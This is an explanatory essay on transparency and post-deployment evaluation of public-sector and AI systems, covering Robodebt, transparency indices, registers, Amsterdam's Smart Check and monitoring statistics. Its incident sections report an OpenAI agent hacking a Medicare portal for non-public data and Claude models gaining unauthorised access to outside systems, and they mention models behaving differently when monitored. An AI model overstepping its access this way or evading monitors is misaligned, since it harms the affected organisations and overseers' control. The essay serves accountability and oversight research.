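This last position is right for decisions that people can legally contest, and it limits how an office may use a model it cannot explain. Such a model can still pick out claims for a caseworker to examine. The caseworker who opened Nora's file would find the loan repayment, ask for the savings statement and approve the claim. If he found undeclared income instead, that finding, not the score, would be the reason for the refusal. The office would still have to tell claimants that they were selected because of a score, and check that the model did not single out some groups without good cause.

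## What transparency requires and how to measure it

Transparency means that a specified audience can get the information it needs to understand, check or contest the whole deployed system. An explanation covers only a single output. Nora can learn from a good refusal letter why the office refused her claim, but not how often the office makes the same mistake, who checked the model, or how many other claimants the model scores.

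### Who needs to know what

For the benefits office, the main audiences are:

| Audience | What they want to do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker who uses the model | Decide when to trust a score | Error rates for different kinds of claim, known weaknesses, notice of updates |
| Claimant | Correct or appeal a decision | The fact that the office used a model, the data it used about her, the rule it applied, and how to appeal |
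| Auditor | Check the office's claims about the model | The model itself, past scores and outcomes, test records, interviews with staff |
| Public | Decide whether the office should use the model at all | Its purpose and cost, the number of people it affects, its errors and incidents, the results of audits |

A legal right to an explanation covers only part of the claimant's row in the table. Publishing the model's code would help an auditor but few claimants. Most claimants would get more from a plain-language leaflet, though it would be of little use to an auditor.

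*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by how much of a system they can see. Outside researchers usually have "black-box" access, which means they can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Trusted third parties get some documents and controlled tests, while a company's own staff can examine everything. But users and outside researchers may notice failures that never occur in controlled tests. Black-box testing works for a public chatbot but hardly works for a model that assesses benefits claims, because a researcher who submitted invented claims would be committing fraud.

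### What Robodebt's debtors could not find out

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme relied on simple arithmetic rather than AI, so a complicated model could not explain its secrecy.

The benefits agency, now called Services Australia, took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and live on benefits. The average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation would show A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when the person earned nothing. People had to disprove the figure, often with payslips from years earlier, or they received a debt.

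The letters asked people to explain a discrepancy but did not make clear that it came from averaging. Debtors also could not have known that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan did not comply with the law.

The errors emerged slowly. In late 2016, volunteers began collecting debtors' stories on a website. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, other debtors could not cite them. In 2019, a legal aid service took two cases to the Federal Court. The agency dropped the first woman's debt before a hearing. In the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful.

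A Federal Court judgment in 2021 put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had also misled the Ombudsman, who had investigated the scheme in 2017.

If the agency running Robodebt had printed the formula on each letter, anyone with irregular work could have seen the mistake by comparing the formula with their payslips. Parliament and the Ombudsman needed the legal advice, which the formula would not have revealed. The tribunal's rulings would have been most useful to other debtors and their lawyers. A single transparency score would have hidden these differences in what each group needed.

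### Counting disclosures

The best-known transparency score rates companies that build foundation models, large models that many other products depend on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checks 100 indicators for each company's flagship model. It awards a point when the company discloses enough about a topic such as its training data, the computing power it used, its risk tests or the model's effects on society. Companies can dispute their scores before publication.

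| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each, and the largest developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and what effects that use has.

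The averages don't cleanly measure change over time. In 2024 companies could write reports specially for the index, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to the index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Newcomers such as DeepSeek and xAI do not explain the whole fall, because Wan and colleagues also list six returning companies that lost between 2 and 37 points. But a returning company could have lost points under the stricter standard without disclosing less. Changes in what a company discloses are better evidence of growing secrecy. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025.

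The score also depends on how much work a company puts into reporting. Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. All three companies in the lowest group were among those six. Companies that want to be open are probably more willing to write their own reports, so doing so may explain only part of the difference in scores.

The index weights every indicator equally, whether it concerns electricity or testing. No company adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlap with the training data, which is one of the most important facts for a buyer comparing accuracy scores. A company can also earn a point by clearly describing a bad practice. The index assesses only developers, so it would not cover a benefits office that built its system on IBM's model and told claimants nothing.

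### Public registers

Registers cover the organisations that use AI systems. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for reporting who owns a tool, what it does, how it affects decisions and what data it uses. It has a short summary for the public and a longer part for specialists. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, which was voluntary at first. It followed a scandal in which the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. An indicator in one of the office's risk models was whether a parent was a Dutch citizen.

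The number of entries is a poor measure of a register, because nobody knows how many there should be. Britain's register held 33 records in January 2025, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. A 2023 National Audit Office survey had already found 32 public bodies using AI, many with more than one tool. Both the register and the use of AI have grown since.

An evaluator can estimate the missing total with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a register lists 60 systems. A journalist searches government contracts and independently finds 40 systems, of which 12 are in the register. The register's estimated completeness is then

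12 / 40 = 30%

and the estimated total is 60 / 0.30, or 200 systems. With only 40 systems in the sample, the 95% interval for completeness is roughly 16% to 44%. The method assumes that the journalist is equally likely to find registered and unregistered systems. A department that hides a tool from the register may keep it out of published contracts too, in which case true completeness is below 30%.

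Counting systems can still give a misleading picture of a register's completeness. If the register lists 60 chatbots and scheduling tools but omits the model that scores every benefit claim, it may cover 30% of the systems but hardly any of the important decisions. Evaluators should therefore also estimate what share of affected people are subject to a listed system. They should read a sample of entries too, because an accurate entry can fail to warn readers of a problem, as "compares benefit records with tax records" would have for Robodebt.

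### How long incidents stay hidden

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released in November at a senator's request.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The incident then passed through these stages:

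| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August at the latest, so it may have known for more than 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

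The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia read it about 36 hours later and did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). By then, officials knew that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

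The measured delay depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency counting from the breach, but 29 counting from the internal record. Legal deadlines often start when an organisation becomes aware of a problem, which is fair because nobody can report what they don't know. But a company judged only on that delay has little reason to look for incidents. Evaluators should record both intervals and ask how thoroughly the company searched for incidents.

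A case at Anthropic shows how much the search for incidents matters. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them in July. The search missed a batch of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the missed batch in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened but within about six weeks of finding it.

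Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. Because it published the size of the search, outsiders can interpret the count of four. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts are much more reassuring than four in 141,000. A company's report of no incidents gives no reassurance if the company hasn't searched for them.

### Whether an outsider can check a claim

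Disclosure is more convincing when someone with no stake in the result can use it to check the organisation's claims. An evaluator could take 20 claims from a company's documents, ask an independent team to test them using the published material, and count the results. If the team confirms six, refutes two and can't test the other 12, it matters both that the company was right in 75% of the testable cases and that outsiders could confirm only 30% of its claims. Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their own evaluations in too little detail for anyone else to repeat them.

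Anthropic was preparing the files for METR, an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, with some parts withheld. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That section covers models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and in it Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low as of July.

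METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

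That last finding means that the omissions would have left someone who read only the public version with too good an opinion of the monitoring, not just less certainty about it. The public can't see the examples, so it can't judge how much weaker the monitoring was, but knowing the direction of the error is still useful.

METR published two further assessments in November, this time with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private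 version, its central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, so it would have passed a simple fact-check. But readers couldn't tell that the company itself considered the opposite plausible. They would have learned far more from a number with its range of uncertainty.

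Anthropic removed more from METR's work when it gave METR more access. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report for their October review, and Anthropic removed nothing from what they wrote, although it had the right to. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

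People affected by a decision can check it themselves by appealing, but the success rate of appeals is hard to interpret. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of those claimants appeal, and 160 win. Then 80% of these appeals succeed, but only 16% of the wrongful refusals are corrected. To estimate how many claims it wrongly refused, the office has to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones. A low number of appeals could mean that decisions are good, or that refusal letters are so vague that people give up. People with Robodebt debts could win at the tribunal from 2017, but each win helped only the person who appealed.

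### Objections to disclosure

The most serious objection is that disclosure often changes nothing. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, observe that audits are meant to hold organisations accountable but rarely do, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect the organisation around it. Robodebt supports the objection, since the government knew about the tribunal's rulings and carried on for more than two years.

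Disclosure is useful only to people who have some power to act on it. A court case that the government could not quietly settle ended Robodebt's averaging. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and strengthened its plans for an AI safety law in 2027. Neither case shows that publication would have been enough without courts, journalists or a parliamentary opposition, but they can do little about a system they don't know exists.

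Kim and colleagues propose a more constructive form of outside review, which they call assurance. Reviewers interview everyone from managers to affected people, examine how the organisation built and runs its system, and recommend improvements. The researchers tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and then interviewed six experts. The reviewers found problems specific to each system. It is unknown whether the systems improved as a result, and two trials would be too few to settle the question.

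A second worry is that people will game published rules. The Kenyan experiment suggests that the harm can be moderate if the designer chooses a rule that resists manipulation. The risk of gaming is a reason to hide certain details from applicants, but not from auditors. Some information can also be published safely, such as how many innocent families a fraud model flagged last year, because it wouldn't help anyone game the model.

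Companies make a similar argument about rivals, as Anthropic did when it removed METR's evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, still favors publishing more. AI companies find it hard to share detailed safety methods privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn from one another mainly through public documents. The two positions are compatible for most evidence, because details of how a company monitors its models are useful to other safety teams, while a trick that makes training faster mostly helps competitors. It is harder to decide whether to publish findings that help both, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

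Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records, but the public usually needs only counts. Even counts can identify people. If an office reports one refused disability claim in a village, neighbours may know whose it was. Statistical agencies therefore merge areas or suppress small numbers. Australia's government did not always protect individual records. In 2017, while the 2014 legal advice was still secret, it gave a journalist details from the file of a woman who had criticised Robodebt in an article.

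Long documents can also bury problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the company's 186-page report of August 2026 contained a great deal of new information but was hard to read. The report included a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Few members of the public will read such a report, but many will read a journalist or blogger who has. The full version is therefore still worth publishing, provided it comes with a short summary that includes the worst parts. An evaluator can test the summary by giving 50 ordinary readers ten minutes with it and asking them what the system does, what has gone wrong and where to complain.

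### Tiered access and its limits

A common answer to all these objections is to give each audience a different level of access. The public sees a summary and the error counts, claimants see their own data, and auditors see nearly everything under a duty of confidentiality. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic took this quite far by letting METR's researchers into its internal systems on much the same terms as its own staff. The hidden incident from January suggests that outside scrutiny can be useful even before the auditor has read anything.

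But tiers make the public dependent on the auditor. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks public reporting by 13 organisations, warns that companies increasingly share information privately, and that this cannot replace public transparency. Cotra worries that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly one. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as possible, so that outsiders have to trust their honesty but don't have to trust their judgement. She concedes that this is never fully achievable. METR's own report on another incident, for example, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

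A company's right to edit an evaluator's report is a particular weakness, even if the company never uses it. METR partly compensates for this by stating what rights the company had, whether the company used them, and whether the missing evidence was important to the conclusions. Public bodies could require the same of anyone who audits their systems. They could also require auditors to state whether the withheld evidence made the system look better or worse, as Jurkovic and colleagues did for Anthropic's monitoring. Readers could then correct for the omission without learning any trade secrets.

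## How to run an evaluation after launch

Auditors depend on records that other people kept. If a benefits office replaces its caseworkers' screening with a model in January, nobody can find out in June what the caseworkers would have done with the same claims. The office therefore has to plan its evaluation before launch. It can do this work in five stages: state what the system is supposed to do and what it will be compared with, run it without using its output, launch it partially, monitor it, and change or withdraw it under rules agreed beforehand.

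### Stating the claim

An evaluation needs a more specific claim than that the model "works well", which is too vague to test. For example, an office can test the claim that, over the next six months, the model will flag fewer applications than caseworkers do now, and that a larger share of those flagged will contain a serious error.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to turn vague concerns about a system into things evaluators can observe. Evaluators start by interviewing the people who will use, oversee or be subject to the system. In the paper's example, a rail operator wants software to rank job applicants. Staff ask whether the tool will save time or create rework, so the evaluation has to cover productivity, perhaps by measuring how long each shortlist takes to produce. The resulting "Context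 Brief" also lists the decisions that the evidence must inform, such as whether to start a pilot or shut the system down.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) is stricter about what an organisation may conclude. Each claim needs someone responsible for its evidence, and a claim about clients is not ready for testing if nobody can observe whether errors reach them. The test data must also match the claim. To claim that a model will work in new offices, an evaluator has to test it in offices not used in its development. An inconclusive result does not count as evidence that the system is robust.

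Lin and colleagues' proposed "evaluation contract" also covers who controls the data and how many opportunities there were for something to go wrong. They warn that an organisation that does not collect this information from the start may never recover it. Context specification is most useful for choosing what to measure, and the other two proposals are most useful for avoiding exaggerated conclusions. It is still unclear whether organisations that use any of the three make better decisions.

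### From a silent run to a full launch

For a benefits office, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | What the office does | Example of a rule for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The model scores every claim, but caseworkers decide without seeing the scores | The model's flags are right at least as often as the caseworkers' flags |
| Partial launch | Caseworkers see the scores for a random fifth of claims | Needless investigations do not increase, and differences between groups stay within an agreed margin |
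| Full launch | Caseworkers see the scores for all but a small random share of claims | The model still finds at least 70% of serious errors |

No claimant loses money during a silent run, and the run also tests the old process on the same claims. It cannot show how caseworkers will react to the scores, so the office also needs a partial launch, ideally using one of the trial designs described earlier.

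A stopping rule should give a numerical threshold, a minimum sample size and the name of someone with the authority to act. The office should agree on the rule early, because people find it harder to give up a project after years of work. The office also has to keep the old process usable, since it cannot easily switch the model off once it has dismissed its caseworkers.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

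In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them, and save €2.4 million a year.

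The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. Its developers left out gender, nationality and, after criticism, age. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical audit by journalists, gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
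|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by that measure, but against Dutch applicants when measured by the share of flags that were wrong.

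The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they had the opposite biases, against women and Dutch nationals.

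To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave those with a non-Western nationality less weight and those with a Western nationality more. Among the rest, they did the reverse. The gap between nationalities nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had made the model less fair to parents, a group the city had not checked.

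The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, had already asked the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables the council had criticised and went ahead, apparently without a second silent run of the corrected model on new applications.

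In 2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications over three to five months (accounts of the dates differ). It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because they published the underlying counts, although the city had calculated these for them. But neither side had a good comparison, because no caseworker had screened the same applications independently. Employees reviewed applications during the pilot,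 but according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, they were checking labels that the model had already assigned.

The city may well be right to call the evidence on bias "inconclusive". Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. With 800 of each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 3,300 men and 3,300 women, or 12 to 21 months at the pilot's pace.

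A simpler explanation for the excess flags is that the model's threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary cases. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. If that score meant a 56% chance of deserving investigation when half of all cases do, it would mean a chance of only about 9% when 7% do. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, and the city could have raised it quite easily.

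In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. That would barely have been enough by the calculation above. Since no amount of testing can provide certainty, the city would have done better to agree beforehand on the largest acceptable gap between groups and to hold its caseworkers to the same standard.

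Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, considered the whole idea a mistake. He pointed out that a model could be fair to migrants and to women overall but still unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Sample sizes strengthen this objection. With the same error rates, comparing a group that makes up 5% of applicants with everyone else would take about 34,000 applications, or more than five years. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Most mistakes by such a system would do much less harm than a needless investigation.

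Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a decision, because it returned applicants to a process the city itself had found biased. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Berkers is right, but this is a reason to fix the caseworkers' screening rather than to accept the model. A withdrawal rule should therefore also cover what will happen to the old process.

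The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as "out of use", but the entry still includes the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. It doesn't include the pilot's results.

### How many cases monitoring needs

Suppose a hospital alarm found 80% of ill patients before launch, and the hospital wants to notice if that falls to 70%. It needs

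n = [1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)²

or about 137 confirmed cases, meaning patients who really had the condition, whether or not the alarm flagged them. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With five confirmed cases a week, the answer takes 27 weeks, during which the alarm misses about 14 more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity. The required time depends heavily on the size of the fall:

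| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Confirmed cases needed | Weeks at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 528 | 106 |
| 70% | 137 | 27 |
| 60% | 36 | 7 |
| 50% | 17 | 3 |

The calculation treats the original 80% as exact. If that figure also comes from a sample, the hospital needs about 300 cases from before launch and 300 from after.

A single hospital can therefore catch a collapse quickly but not a gradual decline. Ten hospitals that pool their cases would have 137 in under three weeks, although the average could hide a problem at one of them. A hospital can also watch faster signals, such as changes in the mix of patients or the share flagged, to decide when to look more closely.

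### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Some outcomes take months to arrive, and the first ones are often unrepresentative. Suppose ten patients fall ill in March and the alarm flags eight. Doctors test those eight and confirm the illness within a week. The other two are diagnosed in June, after their symptoms worsen. A report written in April would put the alarm's sensitivity at 100%, when it is 80%. The hospital should wait to report on March until nearly all diagnoses have had time to arrive.

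Other outcomes stay unknown because nobody investigates the cases the system did not flag. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week. Its model flags 100, of which 40 contain a serious error. To estimate how many errors the model misses, the office re-checks a random 50 of the 900 unflagged claims each week, on paper and without involving the claimants. After 20 weeks it has re-checked 1,000 claims and found 20 errors, a rate of 2%. At that rate, the model misses about 18 errors a week, and its sensitivity is 40/58, or 69%.

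The 95% interval is wide, from about 61% to 80%. The office could narrow it by re-checking more of the claims that scored just below the cut-off, where errors are probably more common. It would then need to correct the estimate for having sampled those claims more often.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test. If the hospital tests each month's cases separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, even if nothing has changed. Testing eight groups for bias would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time, if the results were independent.

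Testing less often would reduce false alarms but delay the discovery of real problems. A better method is a running score, known as a CUSUM chart. In one simple version, the hospital adds three points for each ill patient the alarm misses and subtracts one for each it finds. The score never goes below zero, and the hospital investigates when it reaches 23. While sensitivity stays at 80%, the score reaches 23 by chance about once every 900 ill patients, or three and a half years at five a week. If sensitivity falls to 70%, it reaches 23 after 84 ill patients on average, or about 17 weeks.

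A signal from such a chart should prompt an investigation, not an automatic shutdown. Staff can first check for a software update, a change in how doctors record the illness, or a run of unusual patients. Some events justify stopping the system at once without any statistics, such as when a model suspends payments but was only supposed to recommend doing so.

### What practitioners told NIST

In practice, many organisations have no such plan. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, summarise three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops drew about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, each with its own problems:

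| Category | What organisations monitor | A main gap or barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable reference answers to compare outputs with |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many computer systems |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on how each changes the other |
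| Security | Attacks and misuse | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Complex rules that keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No settled measures of benefit |

Some problems affect all six. Practitioners lack trusted standards, companies have little incentive to share information about incidents, and monitoring is expensive. One participant said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear, which a stopping rule should settle.

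Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. The Amsterdam pilot fits this, since the city tested its model far more thoroughly than it tested how caseworkers worked with it. Their report catalogues concerns, but it does not estimate how many organisations monitor their systems or establish which methods work best.

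### Who has to monitor by law

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk systems, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them and tell the provider about risks. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it would have had both duties under these rules.

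These duties are hardly enforceable yet, because they are subject to the same postponement as the right to an explanation. The new date is December 2027 for uses such as welfare and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), 2028 for some other systems. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it has little force until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply.

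In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. This rule catches few of the errors that matter here, because a missed tumour on one scan rarely looks like a malfunction. The FDA can demand further studies of particular devices, but it has traditionally not required every maker of an AI device to keep measuring the device's accuracy. Its guidance from December 2024 lets makers get advance approval for planned updates if they specify how they will test the updates. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends, but does not require, plans for monitoring performance.

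Under M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, US federal agencies must monitor "high-impact" AI, which includes many systems that affect access to public benefits. They must stop using any such system that does not meet the memo's minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

### Who should measure, and who pays

The organisation that knows most about a system often has the most to gain from a favourable result. But Lin and colleagues accept that excluding operators would make many evaluations impossible, because only operators have the detailed logs. An investigation can fail when access is limited. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed.

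In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so journalists at Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals. This compromise worked, but it took a lot of time, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results, which suggests that it had not stored its data and model versions carefully enough. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) shows that outsiders can sometimes go further. It audits a public employment system in use, drawing on five years of real decisions, and notes that such independent studies are rare.

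FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University, plans to collect its own data instead of using any from vendors. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes panels of thousands of people who would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report how they used, adapted or abandoned them. Scripted chatbots would attempt the same tasks, so that evaluators could see how much human behaviour changes the results. FRAME would then publish indicators such as rework, over-reliance and time saved.

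This could greatly help a buyer choose between products. But the white paper sets out a design and reports no results. A city needs its own records to find out whether it wrongly investigates its residents, because panellists working through invented scenarios cannot show that.

Before launch, buyers should make sure the contract gives them records of every input, output, model version and human decision that the law allows them to keep. The vendor can measure whether the service is running. The buyer should track outcomes, and someone independent of both should choose the random samples and check the analysis.

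Cost is an obstacle, especially for small organisations. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an expert workshop, warns that cost limits who can evaluate AI, and that grants alone are unlikely to sustain independent evaluators. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The projected savings of €2.4 million a year would have covered this in 12 weeks if they had been real. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could instead have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

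Routine monitoring can take much less work than that. If a paper re-check takes half an hour, the benefits office's 50 re-checks a week take 25 hours, less than one full-time job. An office that cannot staff these re-checks should not launch a system that scores 1,000 people a week.
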